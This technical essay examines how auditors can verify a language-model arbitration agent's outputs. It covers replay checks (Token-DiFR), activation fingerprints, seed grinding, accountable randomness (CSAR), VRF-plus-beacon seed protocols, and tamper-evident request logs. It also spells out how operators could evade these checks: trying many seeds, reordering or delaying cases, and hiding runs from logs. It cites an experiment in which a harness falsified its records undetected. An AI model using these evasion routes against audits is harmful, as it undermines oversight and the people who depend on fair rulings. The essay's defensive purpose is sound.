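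### How Token-DiFR compares tokens

The auditor can't demand an identical text, because the rounding differences mentioned earlier can change the output. Processors round after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which changes with the hardware, the software and the number of requests a server is handling. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial services are not deterministic even at temperature 0. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of a large Qwen model on the same input produced 80 different texts.

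Their method, Token-DiFR, therefore measures how far each released token is from the one the auditor would have drawn:

1. The auditor feeds the input and the whole released text through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. This gives the raw scores at every position, typically with three to five times the throughput of generating the text.
2. The auditor uses the seed to regenerate the random amounts that Gumbel-max sampling adds to the scores. Token i gets the total z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i, where ℓ_i is its score, T is the temperature and g_i is the random amount.
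3. The auditor finds the token with the highest total and subtracts the released token's total from it. The difference is the margin, which is zero if the two tokens are the same.

In the refund example, suppose that the seed gives these random amounts at a temperature of 1:

| Token | Score | Random amount | Total | Margin if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.70 | 0 |
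| escalate_case | 1.35 | 1.3 | 2.65 | 0.05 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.9 | −0.10 | 2.80 |

The auditor would draw lookup_order. Rounding could explain an operator that released escalate_case, but it would hardly ever explain deny_request.

One token is rarely enough evidence, so the auditor averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with the average from known honest runs. The auditor also caps each margin so that a few outliers don't dominate the average.

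### What the experiments found

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. They ran each model in nine configurations on 2,000 chat prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. They report about a million tokens per configuration, but their detailed counts range from about 0.4 to 0.8 million. Some configurations were honest and differed only in hardware or software, while others had a deliberate fault. The table shows how often the provider's token matched the one the auditor would have drawn.

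| Configuration | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99% | 99% | 95–100% |
| Working memory stored at 8 bits | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Most of the honest runs had the match rate of over 98% mentioned earlier, but the larger Qwen model fell below it on some hardware and software. Even a wrong seed gives the right token most of the time, because at many positions one token is so probable that almost any seed selects it. But over 300 tokens from the Llama model, an auditor would expect about 3 mismatches with an honest run, 24 with the 4-bit version and 72 with a wrong seed.

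Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a faulty batch gets a worse score than an honest one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For 4-bit compression, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens. On a stricter version that considers only false-alarm rates up to 1%, the larger Qwen model scored 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000. For the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed reliably, and detecting 8-bit working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000.

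Small faults were harder to detect when the auditor had to allow for several kinds of hardware. In that case, the auditor could not use the average margin to detect that the larger Qwen model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even after 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider.

The seed also makes the check harder to evade than black-box tests. A provider using a compressed model can lower the temperature until its tokens are as probable on average as the advertised model's. In the experiments, a test of average probability then performed near chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

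An arbitration ruling of several hundred tokens is long enough to reveal a wrong seed. But an operator might change only the token that states the verdict, which would barely change the average margin over the whole text. Karvonen and colleagues found that averages can miss rare faults, and they recommend also using a score that counts only the largest margins. For rulings, an auditor should check the margin of the verdict token.

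A large margin shows that the provider departed from the auditor's reference configuration, but the reason may be innocent. Karvonen and colleagues audited five commercial Llama services at temperature 0 and found that two of the high-scoring services were using an older prompt template, which probably explained much of the difference. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports that Token-DiFR, with a full-precision model as its reference, flagged honest 4-bit deployments as adversarial in tests on three base models. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't replay the output of a closed model.

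### What rounding leaves open

Because of rounding, even a fixed seed leaves a small probability distribution over tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) defines this distribution by treating the model's computed probabilities as random, since rounding changes them slightly from run to run. A token's fixed-seed likelihood is the probability, over these rounding errors, that the given seed selects it. The auditor flags a token if its likelihood is below a threshold set from honest traffic.

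Inverse-transform sampling gives the simplest example. In the refund case, the boundary between lookup_order and escalate_case is at 0.637. Suppose the seed gives u = 0.630 and rounding has the same effect as shifting u by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, larger than one would expect in practice. The fixed-seed likelihood is then about 0.76 for lookup_order, 0.24 for escalate_case and practically zero for the other two. An auditor without the seed would have to accept all four.

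An operator therefore has some freedom to choose the output wherever two or three tokens nearly tie. The auditor checks each later token against the text already released, so if a run picks a different token at a near-tie, the rest of its text can still pass. An operator could rerun one seed under different server loads and choose among the results. The 80 Qwen texts show that this is possible even with greedy decoding, which has no seed to search over.

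They don't show how often the meaning of an answer changes, which is what would matter to the marketplace. The operator can't decide where the near-ties occur, so it has far less choice than it would with a new seed. Engineers may be able to remove even this freedom. Karvonen and colleagues note that software can already make runs identical on fixed hardware, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an auditor can reproduce a chip's rounding by simulating it in software.

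### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

An auditor can also check the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, reduces the thousands of activations at each position to a few numbers, using a random projection that the provider and the auditor share. The provider sends this fingerprint with the text, and the auditor recomputes it and measures the distance between the two versions. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999.

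The fingerprint doesn't depend on the sampling seed, so it contains no evidence about sampling. On the larger Qwen model, it detected a wrong seed no better than chance at false-alarm rates up to 1%, whether the auditor checked one token or sixteen. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such a fingerprint shows only that the text and the activations are consistent. A marketplace employee could write a ruling by hand, run the advertised model over it, record the activations and pass the check.

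That ruling would fail a replay check, because handwritten text would have large margins under almost any seed. The employee couldn't realistically search for a seed that produces it either. In the Llama experiments, the natural logarithm of a released token's probability averaged about −0.5, so even a typical 300-token answer has a probability of around e^(−150), or 1 in 10^65. Passing a replay check therefore shows that the released text came from the declared model's sampler, apart from the small freedom that rounding allows, so the operator has to find a ruling among honest draws instead of inventing one.

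### Why revealing the seed afterwards does not stop grinding

Finding one is easy for the marketplace, since 30% of the draws favour the seller. In the earlier example, it runs the agent ten times and publishes a ruling for the seller with its seed attached. If we ignore rounding for now and again write f(x, s) for the output, the operator will pass any replay check, for the following reason:

1. The operator draws seeds s₁ to s₁₀ and computes y₁ = f(x, s₁) to y₁₀ = f(x, s₁₀).
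2. An honest operator that happened to draw any one of these seeds first would publish that seed with the same output.
3. The check examines only the input, the seed and the output, and it accepts everything an honest operator would publish.
4. It therefore accepts all ten pairs, including the one the operator chooses.

Replaying an output with its seed proves that the output follows from the seed. It doesn't show whether the operator tried other seeds, because the auditor never sees those runs. A stricter check wouldn't help, because if it rejected a seed and output that the operator had selected, it would also reject the same pair from an honest operator that had drawn that seed first.

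Rounding changes this only slightly. Suppose the check wrongly flags 1% of honest rulings. If the verdict is unrelated to the margins, the check will also flag about 1% of the rulings from an operator that selects by verdict. That operator can run the check itself before publication and discard any ruling that looks likely to fail, so it may get fewer flags than an honest operator.

The published seeds don't help a statistical audit either. If there are N possible seeds, an honest operator publishes each with probability 1/N. An operator that draws twice and favors the seller publishes each seller-winning seed with probability 1.7/N and each other seed with probability 0.7/N. Seeing the seed therefore changes the auditor's odds by a factor of 1.7 or 0.7, the same as seeing only the verdict, so an auditor who sees the seeds needs as many rulings as one who doesn't.

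Karvonen and colleagues briefly consider a provider that generates several candidates at temperature 0 and releases the one that scores best on an audit. They expect the extra cost and delay to make this unattractive. That expectation is reasonable for a provider that cheats to save computing power, but the marketplace would spend far less on extra runs than the commission those runs can save.

Cryptographers have faced the same problem in standards for elliptic curves, the mathematical structures behind much of public-key cryptography. Several standards recommended computing a curve's coefficients by hashing a published seed, and many of them called the resulting curves "verifiably random". The BADA55 Research Team objects that checking such a curve verifies only the hash computation. The curve would pass even if its designers had not chosen the seed randomly. To show how much freedom this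 leaves, the team generated about 250 curves of this kind. The project's white paper is *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014).

The curves that NIST published in 2000, which help secure much of the web, come from seeds like these. Valsorda writes that the US National Security Agency apparently supplied the seeds. That doesn't show that the agency searched for convenient seeds, but checking the hashes can't rule it out.

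### What the methods assume about seeds and logs

The papers on replay avoid the grinding problem by assuming that someone other than the provider controls the seed. Karvonen and colleagues include the seed in the specification the provider must follow, along with the weights and the temperature. For requests above temperature 0, they want providers to let clients specify a seed and to disclose how the software turns it into random numbers. If a client fixes the seed before the run, the provider can't substitute another without failing the check. Their claim that a shared seed leaves providers little room to deviate holds only if the provider didn't choose the seed.

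In the conference version of the paper, Karvonen and colleagues say that shared seeds allow "retroactive verification of any logged inference request". An auditor therefore cannot replay a run that the operator never recorded.

Rinberg and colleagues state their assumptions about logs and seeds more fully. They want to protect a company whose inference server has been compromised, and they assume a secure, append-only log of every input, output and seed for messages leaving that server. They also assume a trusted generator produces the seed and ties it to the request, so that an attacker can't keep restarting the model until it gets the draw it wants. They warn that the guarantees "degrade sharply" if an attacker can influence the randomness.

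These assumptions suit a company that trusts its own log and wants to catch an intruder. But in the arbitration example, the suspect runs the server, the random generator and the log. The log that Rinberg and colleagues describe also covers only messages that leave the server. It could record every such message and still omit nine of the marketplace's ten runs, because hidden draws can stay on the server.

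Rinberg and colleagues allow retries if their number is limited and auditable. For arbitration, the limit would have to be very low. Even with only three attempts per dispute, the operator could raise the seller's chance of winning from 30% to 66%.

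## Fixing the seed before the output is known

A replay check can't stop the marketplace from trying ten seeds, because it accepts whichever one the operator publishes. The remedy is to take the choice of seed away from the operator before it can see where any seed leads. For the arbitration agent, a seed has to meet four requirements:

1. It belongs to one request. If the operator can move seeds between disputes, it can give a seed that favours sellers to the seller it wants to help.
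2. Nobody can predict it until the request is final. Someone who knows the seed can run the agent on several versions of a case and submit the version that wins.
3. No single party can choose or influence it.
4. An auditor can check afterwards that the operator used it.

A seed published with the ruling meets only the fourth requirement. A hash commitment improves on this only if the operator makes it before the case file arrives. Otherwise, the operator can try ten seeds on the file and commit to the one whose ruling it prefers.

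The second requirement is easy to violate by accident. Programmers have long seeded random number generators with the time of day. If the software counts whole seconds, there are only 86,400 possible seeds in a day. Anyone who has seen a few of the generator's outputs can try every seed until one reproduces them, and then compute all later outputs.

Insiders can also exploit a predictable draw. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) cites the case of a US Multi-State Lottery Association employee who installed software on the system that controlled a random drawing. The employee used information from the software to buy winning tickets and was later sentenced to ten years in prison.

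### Replaying a machine that makes random choices

Researchers studying computer networks faced the same problem well before anyone used language models as arbitrators. The PeerReview system detects misbehaviour among computers (nodes) with different owners. Each node keeps a tamper-evident log of every message it sends or receives and of its application's inputs and outputs. Any other node can request this log, run the recorded inputs through a reference copy of the software, and compare the results with the log. A mismatch is evidence that the node misbehaved, and an honest node can use its own log to refute a false accusation.

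PeerReview's comparison with a reference copy works only if the software is deterministic. Suppose an honest arbitration agent draws u = 0.2 and rules for the seller, while the reference copy draws 0.6 and rules for the buyer. PeerReview would report a fault where there was none.

*CSAR*, by Backes, Druschel and colleagues, explains why the obvious repairs fail. If a node writes its seed into the log, everyone who reads the log can predict the node's future choices. Picking a new seed after each audit would let a dishonest node choose seeds that suit it.

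Outsiders can do harm if they can predict random choices. Many internet providers measure their customers' usage by sampling traffic at random. Customers want to verify that the sampling is fair, but if they could predict it, they could hold back traffic whenever the provider was about to take a sample.

CSAR, which stands for "cryptographically strong, accountable randomness", is a generator designed to avoid both problems. It has four goals:

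- The numbers should be as good as truly random ones, even from the point of view of the node that generates them.
- The node should be able to prove that it derived each number correctly.
- Other nodes should be unable to predict future numbers from past numbers and their proofs.
- All this should hold even if malicious nodes take part in choosing the seed.

### How CSAR generates its numbers

CSAR relies on a trapdoor permutation, a function that anyone can compute forwards but only the holder of a secret key can reverse. It uses cubing modulo n:

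f(x) = x³ mod n

Here n is the product of two large primes that the node keeps secret. Someone who knows the primes can compute cube roots modulo n, but as far as anyone knows, nobody else can in a feasible time.

The node starts from a public value s₀. Each later value is the cube root of the one before, so s₁ = f⁻¹(s₀), s₂ = f⁻¹(s₁), and so on. The node hashes each value to get the random number it uses, which hides the algebraic relationship between successive values. To check a number, an auditor cubes the value it was hashed from, confirms that the result is the previous value, and repeats the hash.

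With n = 33 and s₀ = 5, for example, the next value is 14, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The value after that is 20, because 20³ = 8,000 leaves a remainder of 14. An auditor can check both with multiplication. To get the next value, 26, the auditor would have to factor n, which is easy for 33 but infeasible for a number with many hundreds of digits.

In the full construction, the node also hashes the current value at regular intervals before taking its cube root, which the security proof requires. It includes its name and the step number in its hashes so that the random numbers wouldn't repeat even if the sequence of values returned to an earlier point.

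The starting value comes from a joint coin toss between the node and a group of witnesses, who commit and reveal as in the blockchain version and also sign the full set of commitments. The node reveals its number last, so it could try to bias the result by withholding it. But CSAR needs only one toss, when the node first starts, and PeerReview can expose a node that abandons the protocol.

### When the node chooses a bad key

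A dishonest node might still cheat through its choice of n. Cubing is reversible only if neither prime factor of n is one more than a multiple of 3. With n = 35 = 5 × 7, the numbers 2, 22 and 32 all have the same cube, 8. A node whose last value was 8 could continue with any of the three, and each would pass the auditor's cubing check. This would give the marketplace the same advantage as three draws per dispute.

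To rule this out, CSAR makes the node publish the cube roots of several numbers that a hash function derives from n. With a bad n, most numbers have no cube root, so the node probably can't publish all the roots.

The number of these tests matters because a node can also grind over keys. A key like the one in the example has about a one-in-three chance of passing each test. The CSAR software uses five tests, so roughly one such key in 243 passes them all, and a node could generate keys privately until it found one. Values without cube roots would still come up later in the chain, which limits what the node could gain. However, the security proof applies only if the number of tests grows with the desired level of security.

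Backes and colleagues warn that if CSAR used squaring instead of cubing, a malicious node could choose between two values at every step, and auditors would have no efficient way to detect the wrong choice.

Their proof shows that no application could feasibly distinguish CSAR from an ideal machine that outputs truly random numbers. It assumes that cube roots are hard to compute without the key. It also treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are truly random, and requires that the application not use the same hash function.

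### What CSAR costs

The team measured CSAR on a server with a 2.5 GHz processor and a 1,024-bit n. When the node computed random numbers one at a time, each took 1,200 microseconds to generate and 12.7 to verify. To save time, the node can work in blocks, computing the last value of a block first with one slow operation and then cubing backwards from it to get the others. With blocks of 100, generating a number took 19 microseconds on average and verifying it took 6.1.

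They also simulated a web server that stored files for five clients and billed them by picking files at random. Over an hour, CSAR increased the server's log from 56.5 to 56.7 MB, or 0.3%. The data sent to the auditors grew from 12.5 to 13.1 MB. The team reports this increase as 4.2%, although the rounded figures give 4.8%.

Security standards now call for a larger n, which would make CSAR slower. But the arbitration agent needs only one seed per run, and an ordinary generator can use that seed to produce the random numbers for every token. Even the slow method would add about a thousandth of a second to a run that takes many seconds.

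### What a dishonest node can still do

CSAR hides a node's future numbers from everyone except the node itself. This exception is unavoidable when a node generates its numbers without outside input, because it can always calculate them ahead of time.

That would be a serious weakness in the marketplace's case. Suppose the marketplace has 100 inconclusive disputes waiting and can decide their order. It computes the next 100 seeds and runs every dispute under every seed, which takes 10,000 runs and costs $200. Each pairing of a dispute and a seed is a separate draw with a 30% chance of a ruling for the seller. With 10,000 pairings, the marketplace can almost certainly find an order in which all 100 sellers win, and every seed would pass CSAR's checks.

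Kroll and colleagues describe the same trick and suggest that the decision-maker either process cases in a prescribed order or commit to an order before anyone chooses the seed.

A node can also exploit delays. CSAR would run faster if a node took a new number from the chain only after each audit and used an ordinary generator in between. But Backes and colleagues point out that the node could then look at its next random value and, if the value was unfavorable, postpone the action until the next audit gave it a new seed. They consider this especially important where a single value decides whether money changes hands, as in arbitration. A marketplace that could postpone a case once would effectively get two draws.

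The most direct solution is to run a new coin toss with the witnesses for every random number. Backes and colleagues note that this requires a lot of communication but might be feasible where a protocol rarely needs randomness, which seems to be the case with one seed per dispute.

They also consider mixing the messages a node receives into its random numbers, so that the node can predict those numbers only as far ahead as it can predict the messages. This fails if two malicious nodes collude, because each can adjust the messages it sends until they give the other a favourable number. A marketplace and a paying seller could collude in the same way, with the seller adding commas to its statement until the resulting seed produced an outcome in its favour.

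### Keeping private data out of the log

Anyone who replays a run needs all its inputs, so an arbitration log would contain home addresses, photographs and accusations between strangers. Backes, Fiore and Mohammadi (2013), in *Privacy-Preserving Accountable Computation*, object that PeerReview and CSAR inevitably expose private data, including a node's secret keys.

Their solution uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. A node would prove that it computed its output correctly and used properly generated random numbers, while keeping chosen inputs secret.

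CSAR's first goal, that the numbers look random even to someone who knows the seed, is hard to meet because that person can compute the next number and check whether it matches. A truly random number would almost certainly not match. Backes and colleagues prove that no generator can meet the goal unless its designers assume a random oracle, and they know of no suitable hash function that also allows efficient zero-knowledge proofs. They therefore require only that the numbers look random as long as the seed stays hidden.

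With this weaker definition, they build a scheme that supports arbitrary computations and is efficient for algebraic calculations that consist of equations of degree two or less. Their main application is digital signatures, where a signer can prove that it generated its secret key and signatures with accountable randomness, without revealing the key.

A language model performs billions of arithmetic operations per token, so proving an entire ruling this way would be far harder than proving a signature. For arbitration, it is probably more practical to publish the evidence about the seed and let an auditor replay the ruling under a duty of confidentiality.

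### Airport searches

Public authorities also make random choices that people have reason to distrust. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a Princeton CITP blog post, the computer scientist Edward Felten works through the example of an airport security agency that wants to search 5% of travellers at random. Travellers shouldn't know in advance whether they will be searched, but afterwards they should be able to verify that nobody singled them out.

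1. Before the checkpoint opens, the agency picks a secret number R and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, Q.
3. The agency adds the two to get the day's key, K = R + Q.
4. When a traveller arrives, the agency applies a public selection function to K and the traveller's name. For a random key, the function says "yes" to a random-looking 5% of names.
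5. At the end of the day, the agency reveals R, and all travellers can repeat the calculation for their own names.

The agency must commit to R before the dice roll. Otherwise, it could try different values of R until K selected the people it wanted to search. Committing first makes K random even if R is not. R only has to be secret, so that travellers who saw the dice can't work out K.

The scheme detects cheating after the fact but doesn't prevent it. The agency also knows K all day, so a corrupt officer could tell an accomplice whether to expect a search.

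Readers of the post also found problems with the other input, the name. If two people can travel as John Smith, the second can wait to see whether the agency searches the first. Felten agreed that the name has to be a unique identifier that the traveller can't control. He suggested either always searching people on their second pass or adding the time of day to the calculation. But one reader noted that the agency could probably shift the recorded time by a few seconds to change the result. In arbitration, too, an operator that can adjust any input, such as a timestamp or a case number, can grind the output by trying different values until it gets the result it wants.

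### The diversity visa lottery

Kroll, Felten and colleagues apply similar methods to government decisions. They warn that an official who is supposed to decide cases by coin flips could flip many coins first and then choose which result to assign to each case. Computers make this cheating much easier, because a machine that tumbles numbered balls produces only a few results per hour, while a computer can try thousands or millions in minutes.

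Their main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which grants 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries with few recent immigrants. The State Department puts the applicants from each country in random order, and those at the top of each list can get a visa if they pass a background screening. Some applicants suspect that the department favours certain people, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who believe they won by secretly working with the US. The 2012 lottery initially produced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management.

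Publishing the software wouldn't settle these doubts. The software apparently takes its random numbers from the operating system, so a second run gives a different order. The department also can't publish the list of applicants, many of whom want to keep their applications private. It could publish anonymous record numbers instead, but then it could assign the winning numbers to its favourites after the draw.

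Kroll and colleagues propose that the department publish one commitment to its software, long before the draw, and another to the application data. The seed would combine a number the department committed to in advance with random values from a public ceremony or from independent organisations. The department would then publish a zero-knowledge proof that running the committed software on the committed data gives the announced results. The department can't rearrange the applications to suit the draw, because it doesn't know the seed when it commits to the data.

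They acknowledge that this doesn't show that every entry belongs to a real person. The department could add invented applicants and, if one of them won, give the visa to anyone it chose. If 1% of a country's entries were invented, the department could give away about 1% of that country's winning places this way. Similarly, an arbitration operator could register the same dispute more than once, and only a record of every registration can reveal this.

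### Six sources of seeds

The main options for the arbitration agent differ in who can predict the seed and who has to collude to control it. A client here is a buyer or a seller.

| Source of the seed | Who can predict it before the request is final | Who can still select | Collusion that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own seed, revealed afterwards | The operator | The operator, by trying seeds | None needed |
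| Pre-committed chain, as in CSAR | The operator | The operator, by reordering or delaying disputes | None needed; if the rules fix the order, the operator and a client who rewords its statement |
| Client's nonce | The client | The client, if it can run the model | The operator and the client, if only the operator can run the model |
| Operator's committed secret combined with a client's nonce | Nobody alone | Nobody alone | The operator and that client |
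| VRF of the request | The operator | The operator, if it can alter any part of the request | The operator and a client who rewords its statement |
| Beacon value published after registration | Nobody, if the beacon is honest | Nobody, if the beacon is honest | The beacon's operator and either the marketplace or a client |

The client's nonce works well when only the client has an interest in an honest answer, as when someone pays for a chatbot. In a dispute, the two clients want opposite results. If the seller supplies the nonce and can run the model privately, it can search for a nonce that produces a ruling in its favor, just as the marketplace could search for a seed that produces the ruling it wants.

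Combining the nonce with an operator's secret solves this, provided that the operator commits to the secret before it sees the nonce. Otherwise, it can grind the secret. But if the operator is a marketplace that colludes with the seller, it can tell the seller the secret. The buyer therefore has to contribute a nonce too, and the buyer and seller both have to commit to their nonces before either reveals one, so that neither can choose its nonce based on the other's.

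An operator using a VRF can predict each seed because it holds the key. Backes and colleagues, who designed CSAR, also objected that VRFs can't guarantee strong randomness if a malicious party releases extra information about its seed, and that VRFs were much slower than CSAR.

An honest beacon's value is unpredictable, but its users have to trust the operator. Kroll and colleagues report that some people distrust NIST's beacon because the National Security Agency very likely planted a backdoor in a random number generator that NIST had standardised. Physical ceremonies can also go wrong. Someone can load the dice or chill some of the lottery balls, and the 1969 US draft lottery selected too many men born in certain months even though nobody had tampered with it. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend mixing several sources of randomness.

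Certified quantum randomness could reduce the trust that a beacon requires, because the measurements also have to pass a statistical test that predetermined values would almost certainly fail. This addresses the weakness of VRFs, whose outputs follow entirely from a key that someone holds. But a certificate shows only how a number arose, not how many other certified numbers the device's owner discarded, so the marketplace would still have to register the dispute before an outside source produced the number.

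### A protocol for the arbitration agent

The protocol below uses both a VRF and a beacon because each compensates for the other's weaknesses. It also needs a registrar, an independent organisation that timestamps each case.

Before it accepts any disputes, the marketplace publishes a hash of its reference policy, which covers the model's weights, the software, the sampling settings and the instructions to the agent. It also publishes the public key of an elliptic-curve VRF, the type that withstands a dishonest key-holder. Each dispute then goes through six steps:

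1. **Filing.** The buyer and the seller submit their statements and photographs. The marketplace assembles the case file and shows it to both, and each of them signs its hash.
2. **Registration.** The marketplace sends the registrar the next case number in sequence, the hash of the case file, both signatures and the hash of the policy.
3. **Receipt.** The registrar sends a signed and timestamped receipt to the marketplace, the buyer and the seller. It names the beacon pulse that will apply, which is the first one due at least 30 seconds later.
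4. **Pulse.** The beacon publishes its random value.
5. **Run.** The marketplace applies its VRF to the case number, the hash of the case file, the hash of the policy and the pulse. It hashes the output to get the seed, and runs the agent with it.
6. **Ruling.** The marketplace sends the buyer and the seller the signed ruling, the VRF output and its proof.

If one side refuses to sign the case file, the registrar can accept the case without that signature after a deadline. Refusing gives that side no advantage in the draw, because nobody knows the seed yet.

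Suppose the registrar issues a receipt at 14:03:10 and the beacon publishes a pulse on every full minute. This case then uses the 14:04:00 pulse. If the resulting seed gives u = 0.71, the buyer wins. The marketplace can run the agent with a thousand other seeds, but it can't produce a valid proof for any of them.

| Check | Who can do it | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The case file has the hash that both sides signed | Buyer, seller, auditor | A request altered after filing |
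| The receipt is at least 30 seconds older than the pulse | Anyone with the receipt | A registration made after the value was public |
| The pulse has the right index and a valid signature | Anyone with the receipt | A substituted beacon value |
| The VRF proof is valid for this case and pulse | Anyone with the receipt and the proof | A different seed |
| The ruling passes a replay check with this seed | An auditor with the model and the case file | A different model or an edited ruling |

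The buyer and the seller can do every check themselves except the replay, which requires access to the model. An auditor could replay a random sample of rulings and any that a client disputes.

Without the VRF, the seed would become public with the pulse. A seller with a copy of the model and the case file could then compute the ruling before the marketplace released it, and offer the buyer a settlement if the seller was about to lose. Without the beacon, the marketplace could compute the ruling in advance for any wording of the case file. With both, a beacon employee who leaks a value early helps only someone who has the VRF key. The marketplace and the beacon's operator could still cheat together. If the protocol combined pulses from two beacons, the marketplace would need help from both operators.

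The protocol also has to cover legitimate retries, such as those after a tool call that the software can't parse. The marketplace can derive the seed for each attempt by hashing the VRF output with the attempt's number. An auditor can then replay the case from the first attempt and confirm that each discarded attempt failed.

Almost all the added delay comes from waiting for the beacon. With one pulse a minute and a margin of 30 seconds, the wait is between 30 and 90 seconds, or about a minute on average. The signatures, hashes and VRF should take only a small fraction of a second. The wait doesn't limit how many cases the marketplace can handle, because disputes registered around the same time can share a pulse and still get different seeds from their case numbers.

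A one-minute wait is acceptable in a dispute about a damaged parcel, but it would make a chatbot unusable. A chatbot's operator could instead publish commitments to a long list of secrets in advance. Each client would send a nonce with its request, and the operator would combine the nonce with the next unused secret to get the seed. This adds no waiting time and prevents the operator from searching over seeds, as long as the operator can't choose which secret goes with which request.

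## Recording every draw in a request log

The arbitration protocol gives each registered dispute one seed, but the marketplace could still register the same dispute twice and keep the ruling it prefers. At many other services, operators choose their own seeds, so every extra run gives them another usable draw. In both cases, an auditor needs a request log, which is a tamper-evident, append-only record of requests, seeds and outputs. The log must also include every run.

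### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Suppose two marketplaces each keep their log as a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so anyone who kept a recent hash can detect later changes. One marketplace runs the agent once on a dispute and logs the run. The other runs it ten times and logs only the run it releases. Their logs can be identical, so no check of the logs alone can distinguish the honest marketplace from the dishonest one.

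Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a general version of this. If an agent could break a rule without changing the records that an auditor reads, the auditor cannot soundly confirm that the agent kept the rule. Signatures, hash chains and outsiders' copies of the latest hash don't help, because they cover only the entries that the operator submits. Proving a violation is easier, since two signed rulings on one dispute with different seeds would show that the marketplace drew twice.

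Financial auditors distinguish between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event was recorded). Article 12 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, will require the first group of high-risk systems to allow automatic logging from December 2027, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested hash chains on a coding agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also writes the log. They made the harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and adding a sentence the model never wrote in the other half. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. Careful reading didn't expose the omissions either. Asked whether the records were faithful, one language model rejected 7 of the 14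 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, while another rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones.

Draws can also be hidden by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and requests another, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that 19 of 28 records were missing rejected replies, either for this reason or for one other.

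### What an entry must hold

The arbitration log needs an opening entry before anyone knows the seed and a closing entry after the run. If the marketplace wrote only one entry at the end, it could read the ruling before deciding whether to log it.

| Field | Entry | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and attempt number | Opening | Gaps and repeated attempts |
| Digest (hash) of the request | Opening | A changed case file |
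| Hash of the model, software and settings | Opening | A run under a different policy |
| Reason for any retry | Opening | A redraw that no failure explains |
| Seed, with its VRF proof and beacon pulse | Closing | A seed the operator chose itself |
| Digest of the output | Closing | A ruling from some other run |
| Timestamp and hash of the previous entry | Both | Later edits and wrong order |

The buyer and the seller sign the request digest, and the marketplace signs both entries. An independent party also has to sign a receipt for the opening entry, because the marketplace's signature is no evidence of when it wrote the entry or what else it left out.

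*EigenAI* (2026), a design for exactly repeatable model runs, divides some of these signatures similarly. The client signs a request that includes the seed, the decoding settings and identifiers for the software and hardware. The operator signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and posts it publicly. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a broader record for agents, which covers the permissions in force and how often the agent has used each approval. The record's common format doesn't list a seed field. It holds mostly hashes and labels, and the full text is stored elsewhere.

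### Looking for missing runs

Clients can check the log for the runs they know about. If the buyer has a signed ruling with no matching log entry, the operator's signature is evidence that it left out a run. Nobody receives a receipt for a discarded run, however. PeerReview and CSAR can compare a node's log with the messages other nodes received from it, but a hidden draw produces no message to compare.

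*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes the Sello protocol, in which each service an agent calls signs a receipt for every call, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. If the marketplace rented its model from another company, ten runs would produce ten receipts that the marketplace couldn't delete. The protocol fails if the marketplace runs the model itself, because it is then both the caller and the service. It also fails if the marketplace makes its hidden draws with a company that issues no receipts. Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason to issue them today.

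A public log can use independent witnesses to guard against operators that show different logs to different people. The witnesses sign each new root, and clients reject any root without their signatures. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard, in which other systems save the hashes they encounter and periodically check that the log still contains them. Neither method reveals a run that nobody submitted to the log.

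Trusted hardware can count the runs. An enclave is a protected part of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It could hold the only key that signs rulings, run the agent and number each run. If one dispute's ruling were number 16 and the next dispute's were number 26, the auditor would ask about the nine runs in between. The enclave has to advance its counter before it shows the output. Otherwise, the marketplace could read the ruling and cut the power before the run was counted.

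Restarts are a problem because an enclave loses its memory and has to reload its state from the owner's disk. The state is encrypted, but the owner can keep old copies and supply one of those instead, a rollback attack described in *Chimera* (2026). In the arbitration example, the marketplace would reload the state saved after run 16 whenever it disliked run 17, then repeat run 17. The usual defence is a hardware counter that can only go up. The enclave saves the counter's value with its state and, when it restarts, compares the saved value with the current one (*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, 2026). Moving to a new machine would reset the counter, so the scheme in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) carries the old value over as an offset.

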